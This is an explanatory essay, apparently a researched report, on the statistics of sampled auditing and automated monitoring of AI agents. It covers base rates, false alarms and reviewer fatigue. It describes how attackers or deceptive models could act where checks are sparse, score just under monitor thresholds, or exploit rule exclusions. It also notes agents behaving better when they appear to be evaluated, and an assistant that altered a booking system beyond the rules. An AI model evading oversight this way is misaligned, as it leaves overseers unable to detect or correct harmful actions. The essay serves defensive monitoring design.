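# Attacks hidden in ordinary traffic and the limits of sampled auditing of AI agents

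## What does it mean for an attack to hide in ordinary traffic?

An attack hides in ordinary traffic when the attacker uses actions that resemble many harmless ones and so get little scrutiny. A card thief makes many small purchases instead of one large one. An intruder with a stolen password logs in during office hours and opens the files that the password's owner opens every day. Neither has to defeat a strict check, because strict checks are rare for such ordinary actions.

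The same problem arises with AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model and software that gives the model tools, so that it can plan and act on the outside world. Agents read email, edit files, run commands and pay invoices. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written with the cyber agencies of four allied countries, warns that agents can act faster than humans can monitor them, so that malicious behaviour goes unnoticed. Somebody has to decide which actions to examine closely, and some AI companies already examine only a sample of what their agents do.

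### Why the mass gets a light look

Checking costs money. In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) put the average cost of a tax audit in the United States at $6,418 face-to-face and $564 by mail. The tax authority did more than 80 percent of its audits in person in the 1990s, but by 2023 it did about 85 percent by mail.

Financial auditors follow written rules for this trade-off. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies in the United States. Its *AS 2315* lets an auditor accept some uncertainty when examining everything would cost too much relative to the harm of a wrong conclusion. The auditor individually examines any item in which a single error could exceed the tolerable total, then sorts the rest into groups of similar items and samples from each group.

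This is a sensible way to look for mistakes, because where they occur does not depend on what the auditor checks. A clerk makes typing errors on large and small invoices alike, but an embezzler who learns that the auditor examines every payment above $10,000 will write payments of $9,000. Reviewers may then find little among the small payments because they seldom look there, and take the small number of findings as a reason to keep checking them so rarely.

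Auditing rules also take this into account. The PCAOB's *The Auditor's Responses to the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2010) called for auditors to make part of their work unpredictable, for example by arriving unannounced or testing small items and accounts they would otherwise have skipped based on their risk assessment.

### The vocabulary

A *stream* is a class of similar activity that gets the same level of checking, such as card payments under $50 or routine file edits by agents. A *malign action* is one that does or prepares serious harm, whether a person, an outside attacker or the AI system itself is behind it. Examples include an edit that adds a back door to a program and one that switches off the log that would show a break-in. A *trajectory* is the whole recorded sequence of an agent's steps on one task, such as from reading a bug report, through a dozen edits and tests, to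 the finished repair. A *review* is a thorough check of one item by a person or a strong AI model that ends in a judgement, as when an engineer reads an edit line by line and marks it harmless.

The *sampling rate* is the share of a stream's items that reviewers pick; 20 out of 1,000 edits is 2%. *Coverage* is the share of all activity that they could have picked. If agents make another 1,000 edits through a tool that keeps no log, coverage is 50%, and raising the sampling rate cannot make up for the missing half. The same problem is well known in accounting. The PCAOB points out that an auditor cannot find omitted entries by sampling the recorded ones, and must instead sample another source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents.

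The *base rate* is the actual share of items that are malign. *Prevalence*, a term from content moderation, is the same share as estimated from a sample. If 3 of 1,000 posts break a rule and a sample of 500 contains one of them, the base rate is 0.3% and the measured prevalence is 0.2%.

Checks also make errors, and three numbers describe them. Suppose a company tests a *monitor*, an automated checker (often an AI model) that scores or flags actions or trajectories. The test set holds 1,000 file edits, 100 of which the company's staff wrote to be malign. The monitor flags 80 of those 100, and also 90 of the 900 harmless edits. Its *sensitivity*, the chance that it recognises a malign item it checks, is 80%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items it flags, is 10%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged items that are malign, is 80 out of 170, or 47%. Human reviewers have a sensitivity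 too, because an auditor can examine every document and still fail to recognise the error in one of them.

The remaining terms describe how items are chosen for review. A *gate* is a quick first check that decides which items go on to a more thorough one. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) sets out a design in which an agent's proposed action goes to an AI auditor only if it triggers a rule. The auditor then reads the agent's recent records and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. *Risk-weighted review* means picking items more often when a score or rule marks them as more dangerous, such as one in ten edits to the code that handles passwords and one in a thousand edits to the help pages. A *random floor* is a minimum rate for randomly sampling every stream, including those the organisation thinks are safe. With a floor of one in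 a thousand, reviewers keep reading some edits to the help pages however clean their record has been.

### What an audit is for

People use audits for three different purposes, and a number of reviews that is easily enough for one can be far too few for another.

One goal of an audit is to catch a particular malicious item. Under random sampling, the chance that reviewers pick a given item equals the sampling rate, so a 95% chance of picking one bad edit out of 1,000 takes 950 reviews, and out of 1,000,000 it takes 950,000. The task is easier if finding any one of several bad items is enough, which statisticians call discovery sampling. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, guidance from the American national laboratory PNNL on sampling an area divided into a grid, bases the method on the probability of finding at least one unacceptable cell. Whether finding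 one is enough depends on what the discovery leads to. Finding one of ten planted back doors may expose the account behind the other nine, but if the ten are unrelated, the other nine stay in place.

Reviewers can also use a sample to estimate how common malign items are. For this they need to find only a representative share of the malign items, not any particular one. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who examines 50 of 1,000 items, finds $3,000 of overstatement, and projects $60,000 for the whole. As long as the sample is a small part of the stream, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of reviews and how rare the malign items are, and hardly at all on the size of the stream. A random sample of 1,000 gives about as precise an estimate for ten million items as for a hundred thousand. The US tax authority estimates unpaid tax this way, by auditing a random sample of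 returns. Its examiners miss some of what they are looking for, and the authority corrects for that. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report from the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the correction raised the estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. So even a large, properly random sample can give a badly wrong estimate if reviewers often fail to recognise the items they are looking for.

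When a sample contains no defects, an auditor can easily confuse the chance of detecting a problem with confidence about how many defects exist. *Confidence Probability versus Detection Probability*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses the example of an inventory of 100 items. Before sampling, an auditor might promise a 95% chance of detecting the problem if more than 5 items are defective. After finding no defects, the auditor might declare 95% confidence that no more than 5 items are defective. These are different claims, and their probabilities can differ considerably for the same sample size. Both probabilities depend heavily on what the auditor believed beforehand about the number of defects.

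The last job is deterrence. Inspections by the IAEA, the international nuclear watchdog, are meant to discourage states from diverting nuclear material by creating a risk of early detection. For taxes, Beer and colleagues distinguish between the general deterrent effect on everyone who might face an audit and the specific effect on those who have just been through one. The amount of checking needed to deter someone depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose a fraudster gains $100 from each false claim that passes and loses $10,000 on each one that a reviewer catches. If reviewers sample 1% of claims and recognise every false claim they read, a hundred false claims bring in $9,900 on average and cost $10,000. The fraud is unprofitable even though 99 claims in 100 get through. If the only penalty were losing a throwaway account worth $50, reviewers would have to catch more than two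 claims in three to make the fraud unprofitable. In either case, the penalty only deters someone who knows or suspects that reviews happen.

### Where malign agent actions come from

A person with legitimate access can misuse an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical insider who asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch on all machines and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it destroys evidence as part of a routine maintenance job.

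An outsider can also manipulate somebody else's agent, usually through prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in an email, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. Another method is to tamper with a model during training to give it a hidden back door. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent relies on and, through it, uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every step.

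Finally, a model can do harm with no attacker present. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, argued in a letter to NIST that existing security frameworks cover outside adversaries and deliberate misuse by people but have no category for this. One of its examples is an agent that has no access to the personnel system but works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters, all of which it is allowed to read. A small real case came up in August 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules permitted. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Incidents like these fall well short of serious harm, and nothing in them suggests that the agent tried to hide what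 it did. But the Directorate also notes that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, including hiding their intentions. A model that did this while pursuing something harmful would have the same reason as a human fraudster to act where checks are sparse.

For some purposes, the cause of an agent's dangerous action does not matter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, groups misaligned instructions, adversarial inputs and accumulated errors together in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), because any of them can lead an agent to take consequential actions outside its intended scope. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) similarly argues that a monitor should judge what the agent does, since catching a dangerous action is the same task whatever caused it.

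That seems right for designing a monitor, but less so for deciding what to review. An agent that misreads its instructions does so without regard to the audit plan, so a random sample gives a fair picture of its errors, as it does of the clerk's typing errors. Insiders, outside attackers and deceptive models may all adapt to the plan. An insider risks losing a job, while an outsider who injects instructions from abroad may lose only one attempt. It is harder to say whether the prospect of review can deter a model. Agents sometimes behave better when they appear to be under evaluation, which suggests that expecting a check can matter, but good behaviour during a test is weak evidence of what a model would do when it judged a check unlikely.

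### A running example

In a hypothetical organisation, AI agents take 1,000,000 routine actions and 10,000 high-impact actions a day. Routine actions include file edits, searches and status messages. High-impact actions are those where an error does serious damage or is hard to reverse, such as making payments, changing access rights and deleting important records. Of the 1,010,000 actions, 20 are malign, a base rate of about one in 50,000. The organisation has capacity for 10,000 thorough reviews a day. At ten minutes each, these would fill an eight-hour day for about 208 people, so AI models would probably have to do most of the reading.

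All these numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy. In the simplest version, every action appears in the log, each review covers one action, and a human or AI reviewer recognises every malign action they read. None of these conditions holds reliably in real organisations.

The budget comes to just under 1% of all actions, and it also happens to equal the whole high-impact stream. That permits two extreme plans:

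| Stream | Actions a day | Reviews if spread evenly | Reviews if high-impact actions come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,000,000 | about 9,901 | 0 |
| High-impact | 10,000 | about 99 | 10,000 |

Under the even plan, about 9,900 high-impact actions go through each day without review. Under the other plan, reviewers read every high-impact action and no routine ones. The example doesn't specify how the 20 malign actions are split between the two streams. If they are accidents, the organisation can try to measure the split. If a person or model chooses where to place them, the split depends on which plan the attacker believes is in force.

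## How likely is a random sample to catch a rare bad action?

Suppose the organisation in the running example follows the even plan and draws its 10,000 daily reviews at random from all 1,010,000 actions. Its reviewers then have about an 18% chance of reading at least one of the day's 20 malign actions, so they miss all 20 on roughly four days out of five.

### The detection formula

The easiest way to get that number is through the chance of missing everything. Let p be the sampling rate, here 10,000 out of 1,010,000, or 0.99%. Each malign action escapes the sample with probability 1 − p. If there are k malign actions and each faces its own independent draw, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of picking at least one is therefore:

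1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.0099 and k = 20, the chance that all escape is 0.9901^20, or about 0.82, which leaves 0.18.

Picking exactly 10,000 actions makes the draws slightly dependent, because each action picked leaves one fewer place for the others. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives both the simple formula and an exact one for samples of fixed size. The two differ noticeably only when bad items make up a large share of the total. If 50 of 100 items are bad and an auditor draws one, the true chance of finding a bad one is 50%, while the simple formula gives 39.5%. For 20 bad actions in a million, the difference is negligible.

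Reviewers also have to recognise what they read. The PCAOB points out that the statistics of a sample concern only whether errors land in it in proportion, not how the auditor treats them. If reviewers have sensitivity s, they catch any given malign action with probability ps, and the formula becomes:

1 − (1 − ps)^k

In the running example, the daily chance of a catch falls from 18% to about 15% if sensitivity is 80%, and to about 9% if it is 50%. The chance depends only on ps, the sampling rate multiplied by the sensitivity, so doubling the number of reviews by rushing them doesn't help if reviewers then recognise only half as large a share of the bad actions they see.

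This version of the formula assumes that misses are independent. If all 20 actions use the same trick, reviewers who miss it once will probably miss it again. This hardly changes the result at a 1% sampling rate, because reviewers seldom read two of the 20 on the same day, but it matters a lot at high rates. According to the formula, reviewers with 80% sensitivity who read everything would be almost certain to catch at least one of the 20. If there is instead a 20% chance that the trick fools them every time, the chance of a catch is 80%, and more reviews don't raise it.

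### How many malign actions come before a catch

The formula also shows how many malign actions must occur before reviewers have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The rates below cover a range Anthropic has published for monitoring parts of its internal AI traffic.

| Sampling rate | Malign actions needed, perfect reviewers | Malign actions needed, 50% sensitivity | Average position of the first malign action sampled |
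|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 23 | 4th |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 20th |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 100th |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,995 | 500th |
| 0.02% | 14,978 | 29,956 | 5,000th |

Dividing 3 by the sampling rate gives a good approximation of the second column. When p is small, (1 − p)^k is very close to e^(−pk), where e is about 2.718. This falls to 5% when pk is about 3, so k is about 3/p. At a rate of 0.2% this gives 1,500, and at 0.02% it gives 15,000. A 99% chance of catching at least one malign action takes about 4.6/p of them, and a 50% chance takes about 0.7/p.

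The last column is 1/p, for the same reason that the first six on a die comes, on average, on the sixth roll. In the running example, the first malign action that reviewers read is on average the 101st, about five days in, after 100 have gone unread. The chance of a longer wait than this is 37%. An organisation can absorb a hundred small fraudulent refunds but not a hundred stolen customer databases, so whether it can tolerate this many missed actions depends on the harm each one does.

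### Discovery sampling in financial audits

Accountants faced this problem long before there were AI agents to audit. Until about 1900, many audits covered every transaction, according to the *Proposed Audit Guide* (1982), a draft from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). As companies grew, this became impractical, and auditors began testing a sample, but for decades they had no agreed way to choose its size. In 1955 the AICPA's predecessor published the sample sizes that several accountants thought necessary for the same audit, and found no clear pattern in them.

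Auditors use discovery sampling when the thing to find is rare and serious, such as fraud. In GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), they first choose the error rate they would find intolerable and the chance they want of finding at least one error if the rate is that high. For 500 items, an intolerable rate of 1% (5 errors) and a 95% chance, they need a random sample of 225 items. They examine these until they find an error, and may then extend the review to all 500. If they find no errors in the sample, they conclude that the rate is below 1%.

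GAO also has the auditors treat finding a single error as proof that the rate is at least 1%, which is too strong. If only one of 500 items were wrong, a rate of 0.2%, 45% of such samples would include it. Extending the review is still sensible, since someone looking for fraud will want to know what else is there.

The sample has to include 225 of the 500 items, nearly half, because there are only five errors to find. A million items with the same 1% error rate would contain 10,000 errors, and about 299 reviews would be enough. So testing a big stream for an intolerable error rate takes relatively few reviews, provided the rate is not tiny. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) rely on this in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They propose that auditors question AI developers about AI-assisted work to check that somebody on the team understands it. If a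 quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, and at such lower rates the paper recommends using signs of risk to choose what to audit.

The running example is far outside that range. Its base rate is about 0.002%, and a 95% chance of sampling at least one of the day's 20 malign actions would take about 140,000 reviews, 14 times the budget.

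### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read n random items and find nothing malicious. Hanley and Lippman-Hand dealt with this situation in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Under the rule of three they describe, if none of n patients has suffered some event, doctors can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

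If the base rate of bad actions is b, the chance that n random reviews all come back clean is (1 − b)^n. The largest b that still gives a clean sample at least 5% of the time is about 3/n.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to check the claims of surgeons who had begun to remove gallbladders and appendixes by keyhole surgery. None of the published series they examined reported an injury to a major blood vessel that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

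In the running example, a day of 10,000 clean reviews gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the rate of malign actions, or about 300 a day across 1,010,000 actions. The organisation has 20 a day, so most daily samples will be clean, but a single clean sample would also be compatible with 15 times as many. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the malign actions they read, the limit rises to about 380 a day.

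Sampling is less useful when the harm needs to happen only once, as when an agent sends the customer database to a stranger. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the day contained one such action or none. A sample of 10,000 actions is certain to be clean if there was none and has a 99% chance of being clean if there was one, so a clean sample should lower the auditor's probability that there was one only from 50% to 49.7%. If the alternative to none had been 20 malign actions, the clean sample would have lowered the probability to 45%, and with 300 it would have lowered it to 5%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against many malign actions but almost no evidence against a single one.

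Sampling over a longer period helps only against an attacker who acts repeatedly. If someone performs one malign action every day for a year, reviewers have a 97% chance of reading at least one of them. If the attacker acts on only one day, sampling on the other 364 days doesn't improve the chance of catching it. Only a nearly complete review comes close to ruling out a single action. *Missing data as data* gives an everyday example. If 99% of a city's people report no burglaries, burglary is at least rare there, but hearing the same from only 10% of them leaves much more room for doubt.

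Tests of AI agents have the same limit. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes audits of AI research agents that use 96 independent runs. If the outcome auditors are looking for never occurs in those runs, they can be 99% confident that its rate is below 5%. But an outcome with a rate of 1% would not appear in 38% of such audits.

A serious objection to the rule of three is that it ignores what people knew before they took the sample. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast dye for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. But suppose a doctor's best guess beforehand was that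 the two dyes were about equally risky, and the doctor was 95% sure that the new dye's risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 clean cases, that doctor should expect a risk of about 0.02% and be 95% sure that it is below 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues argue that using 3/n as though it were an estimate only looks careful and can lead to bad decisions.

The figure 3/n is an upper bound on the rate of bad actions, not a best guess. Past experience can lower that bound, but it is unclear how far for an AI agent. A company that has watched one agent do the same work for a year has some reason to expect similar behavior to continue. That record is much less useful once a new model takes over the job or an outsider begins to attack the agent, which is when the company most needs its sample.

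### Sampling actions or whole trajectories

So far each draw has picked a single action. Reviewers could instead draw whole trajectories and read them from start to finish, which considerably changes the odds of catching a bad action.

Suppose every trajectory in the running example has 200 actions, and all 20 malign actions are in one of them. If reviewers pick 1% of trajectories at random, they have a 1% chance of picking the bad one. If they instead pick 1% of actions, they have an 87% chance of picking at least one from the bad trajectory, since 1 − 0.99^200 is 0.87. But because only 20 of its 200 actions are malign, the chance of picking at least one malign action is 18%.

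Reviewing 1% of trajectories takes about as much work as reviewing 1% of actions, because 1% of the trajectories contain about 1% of the actions. Both methods also show reviewers the same number of malign actions on average, 0.2 a day. Sampling trajectories selects all 20 malign actions on one day in a hundred and none on the other 99, while sampling actions selects them on more days but usually one at a time.

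On these numbers, picking single actions looks much better, but this assumes that a reviewer can recognise a malign action without seeing what came before it. Deleting a folder may be routine cleaning or the destruction of evidence, depending on the previous steps. Even so, reviewers of single actions would do better than perfect readers of whole trajectories if they recognised more than 5% of the malign actions.

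Combining the methods by picking 1% of actions and reading the full trajectory around each would require reviewers to read most of the day's work, because the picks fall in 87% of the harmless trajectories too. Reading a few steps on either side of each pick takes less time, and helps when those steps are enough to make sense of the action.

Trajectory sampling does badly here only because the malign actions are clustered. If they were in 20 different trajectories, sampling 1% of trajectories would also have an 18% chance of finding one, and the reviewer would have the full context. So k in the formula has to count the affected units of whatever kind reviewers sample, and an attacker may be able to choose that number. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which is about checking AI computations that a client has outsourced, assumes an adversary who knows how the client divides the work into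 blocks. Such an adversary confines the tampering to as few blocks as possible, and the chance of detection at a given sampling rate depends on that minimum.

### What random sampling does well

Despite these limits, random sampling doesn't require reviewers to know in advance what an attack will look like. Reviewers who look for large payments or strange commands can miss attacks they didn't anticipate. A random sample gives every action the same chance of review, including an attack nobody has thought of.

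This holds only if the sample is random. In a random sample, every item has a known, nonzero chance of being selected, and the auditor's preferences play no part. GAO distinguishes this from a haphazard sample, such as the poison gas shells stored closest to a bunker's entrance.

Because those chances are known, reviewers can also make unbiased estimates of the number of malign actions. If they pick one action in 101 and recognise every malign one they read, they can count each find as 101 malign actions in the stream. The estimate for a single day is useless, since it will be 0 on most days and 101 or more on the rest. But over a year of the running example, reviewers would expect about 72 finds, enough to put the daily number of malign actions between roughly 15 and 25. They would still miss about 7,200 of that year's 7,300 malign actions.

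The drawback of random sampling is that nearly all the reviews go to harmless actions. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that shows human reviewers where the behaviour of one group of AI agents differs from that of another. In three test settings, its users reached a confirmed problem with 6 to 23 times less review effort than uniform random sampling would have taken.

The estimates also depend on the sample being drawn fairly. Karamuk and colleagues consider an organisation that gives an auditor a 10% sample of its own 1,000 items, 10 of which are bad. A single fair draw misses all ten bad items 35% of the time. If the organisation can secretly draw five samples and submit the one it likes best, it can submit a sample with no bad items 88% of the time.

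## Why does checking everything automatically not solve the problem?

A monitor can check every action, unlike random sampling, and OpenAI already runs one over nearly all the activity of its internal coding agents. But someone still has to find out which alerts are real. When malign actions are very rare, most alerts are false even if the monitor is very accurate.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

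Suppose the organisation in the running example uses a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate to check all 1,010,000 daily actions. It flags 18 of the 20 malign actions and about 1,010 of the 1,009,980 harmless ones. Only 18 of its roughly 1,028 flags are therefore correct, a precision of about 1.75%.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, then:

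precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

The rule is easier to follow with odds. Before the check, the odds that an action is malign are 1 to about 50,500. An alert multiplies these odds by s/f, here 900, to give 1 to 56. The action is still probably harmless, even though the alert is strong evidence that it is malign.

At such a low base rate, lowering the false positive rate, f, can improve precision far more than raising sensitivity can. Perfect sensitivity would raise precision only from 1.75% to 1.94%, while a tenfold cut in false positives would raise it to 15%.

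| False positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 101,000 | 18 | 0.02% |
| 1% | about 10,100 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | about 1,010 | 18 | 1.75% |
| 0.01% | about 101 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.002% | about 20 | 18 | 47% |

For half the alerts to be true, the monitor's false alert rate has to be about one in 56,000 harmless actions. By the rule of three, a company would have to run the monitor on about 170,000 harmless actions without a single false alert to be 95% confident that the rate is this low.

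Precision also depends on how common misuse is in the traffic. The monitor used earlier to illustrate the vocabulary, with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, had a precision of 47% on a test set in which a tenth of the edits were malign. Its precision would be 0.016% in the running example. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* warns against relying on a benchmark's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, because benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does.

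Even at a precision of 1.75%, reviewing alerts would be much better than random sampling. The organisation could review all 1,028 alerts with about a tenth of its budget and catch 18 malign actions a day, instead of one every five days. This would only work if the monitor's false positive rate were as low as 0.1%, reviewers stayed attentive through 56 false alerts for every true one, and the attacker didn't learn what the monitor misses.

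### Axelsson's analysis of intrusion detection

Computer security researchers encountered this problem in the 1990s. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The paper's example is a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 20 records in a million show an intrusion, almost the same base rate as in the running example. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

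If the software caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions, which is more realistic, 58% would be. Axelsson concluded that a useful system needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 1,000, the officer would get about 100 false alarms a day (counting ten records as one event) and at most two real ones. Axelsson expected that at that rate nobody would care when the alarm went off.

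This result depends on the ratio of intrusions to records, not on the number of records. A site with ten times as many of both would have the same precision, although its staff would have ten times as many alarms to read. Axelsson admitted that his figure for that ratio was a subjective guess. If intrusions were ten times rarer, the false alarm rate would have to be ten times lower to keep the same precision.

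The requirement that about half the alarms be real is also open to question. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms and relied on research from places such as power stations and paper mills. That research suggested that most operators no longer trust an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. But a team willing to read 50 alarms for each real one could accept a false alarm rate about 50 times higher.

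The result also depends on what counts as one item. If the software judged each user's whole day instead of each event, two intrusions among 24 users would give a base rate of 8%, and a false positive rate of 1% would be low enough. Axelsson recognised that someone using a stolen identity might affect far more than ten records, and left the choice of unit to future work.

A monitor that checks every call also has more chances to raise a false alarm over a whole task than on a single call. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector for tool calls in which an AI agent leaks information. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, the detector flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes. The figure would have been 69% if the errors were independent, but the flags clustered in some episodes. A company that halts an agent's whole task after any flag therefore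 needs a much lower false alarm rate per call than one that only reviews the flagged call.

In 1999 Axelsson doubted that any detector could achieve a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of all intrusions. A longer version published in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compared this target with published tests and was less pessimistic. Detectors that flag unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, but the best of those that match known attack patterns came close to the target. These pattern-matching detectors caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to them, though. Axelsson also suspected that the harmless test traffic varied too little to trigger many false alarms.

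### Alerts in real security centres

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes the later research on alert overload as a response to Axelsson's result. Some of the best measurements come from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, although software handled some of them automatically from 2020. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to successful attacks.

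The other alerts were not all errors. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched something that had a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps for an old system. Axelsson's model has no category for benign triggers. More accurate pattern matching wouldn't remove them, because the matches are already correct. To rule them out, the monitor would need more information about the organisation.

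Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, heard much the same from 21 practitioners at seven security centres. In their separate survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 agreed that the number of alerts is overwhelming. They also recount the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

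The 0.01% figure partly overstates how hard the task is, because a single attack can set off many alerts. In November 2021 an intruder who got into one server through a misconfigured database set off about 1,100 alerts, and an analyst needed to take only one of them seriously. But Yang and colleagues examined 11 successful attacks and found that the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of them, even to an analyst who read every alert.

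### Unread alerts and the zone below the threshold

When reviewers can't read every alert, they are again checking only a sample, this time of alerts. Recent measurements suggest this could easily happen with AI agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that can block the actions of the company's coding agent. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the monitor's quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls. At that rate, the organisation in the running example would get about 86,000 alerts a day and could review 12% of them. If its reviewers chose alerts at random, they would catch about two of the day's 20 malign actions, even though the monitor had flagged nearly all of them.

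Anthropic's second, more careful check brought the false positive rate down to 0.4%, or about 4,000 alerts a day in the running example, which reviewers could manage. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic measured the 17% on only 52 real cases, so the true share could plausibly be from under 10% to about 30%.

False positive rates also vary widely between tools. *SkillGate* (2026) compares scanners that detect malicious "skill" files, which give coding agents extra instructions. On 1,500 harmless files, the paper's own scanner wrongly flagged 1.13%, while two existing scanners flagged 17.4% and 50.4%.

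An organisation with too many alerts can raise the threshold score at which its monitor sends one. Suppose this cuts the false positive rate in the running example from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the sensitivity from 90% to 60%. Reviewers would then get 113 alerts instead of 1,028, and 12 of them would be true. But six malign actions a day that used to trigger an alert would now score just below the threshold, and nobody would review them. The change may still be worthwhile if the malign actions are accidents, but an attacker who can work out roughly where the threshold is can aim for scores just under it.

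Some monitors can't reduce their alerts this way. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that if a monitor gives its highest possible score to 1% of harmless trajectories, no threshold can bring the false positive rate below 1% without switching off alerts entirely.

Security teams also reduce alerts by adding exclusions to their detection rules, such as one that makes a rule ignore the nightly backup program. *The Exclusion Ratchet* distinguishes this from sorting alerts by priority, which leaves the rule intact. An exclusion narrows the rule permanently, and exclusions accumulate. An intruder who takes over the backup program can then do things that would raise an alert if any other program did them.

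### Why people miss rare things

The figures so far assume that reviewers recognise every malicious action they read. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published an experiment in 2005 in which volunteers searched for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people give up each search sooner after seeing many images without a target.

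Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), tested another explanation, that people see the rare target but answer too hastily. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and food. Half of them could not change their answers, and they missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when only 2% did. The others, who could press a key to correct their previous answer, missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant in such a small group. Many of the misses were therefore hasty answers by people who had seen the tool.

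A precision of 1.75% is close to the 2% in this experiment. If reviewers in the running example also missed 31% of the 18 malign actions that the monitor flags, they would catch about 12.

Individual kinds of attack can be much rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game where players look for 78 kinds of illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

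Researchers have tried many remedies, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including forced delays and showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Having two people search has had mixed results. Becker and colleagues had more success when they planted extra targets among the real images and told volunteers at once whether they had found them. The volunteers then found more of the real targets, with no increase in false alarms. But when they had to look for two different letters and only one of them was planted, they got no better at finding the other. Many countries already require airports to project fake weapons into X-ray images of bags, mainly to train and test screeners. Planting fake attacks among an agent's actions would probably help reviewers most with attacks that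 resemble the fakes.

The evidence is less clear on how much rarity affects careful professional review. Becker and colleagues cite studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners, while Fleck and Mitroff cite a radiology study that found no significant effect. Fleck and Mitroff also note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, while screeners spend 3 to 5 seconds on a bag. A ten-minute review of an agent's action is more like the radiologist's work.

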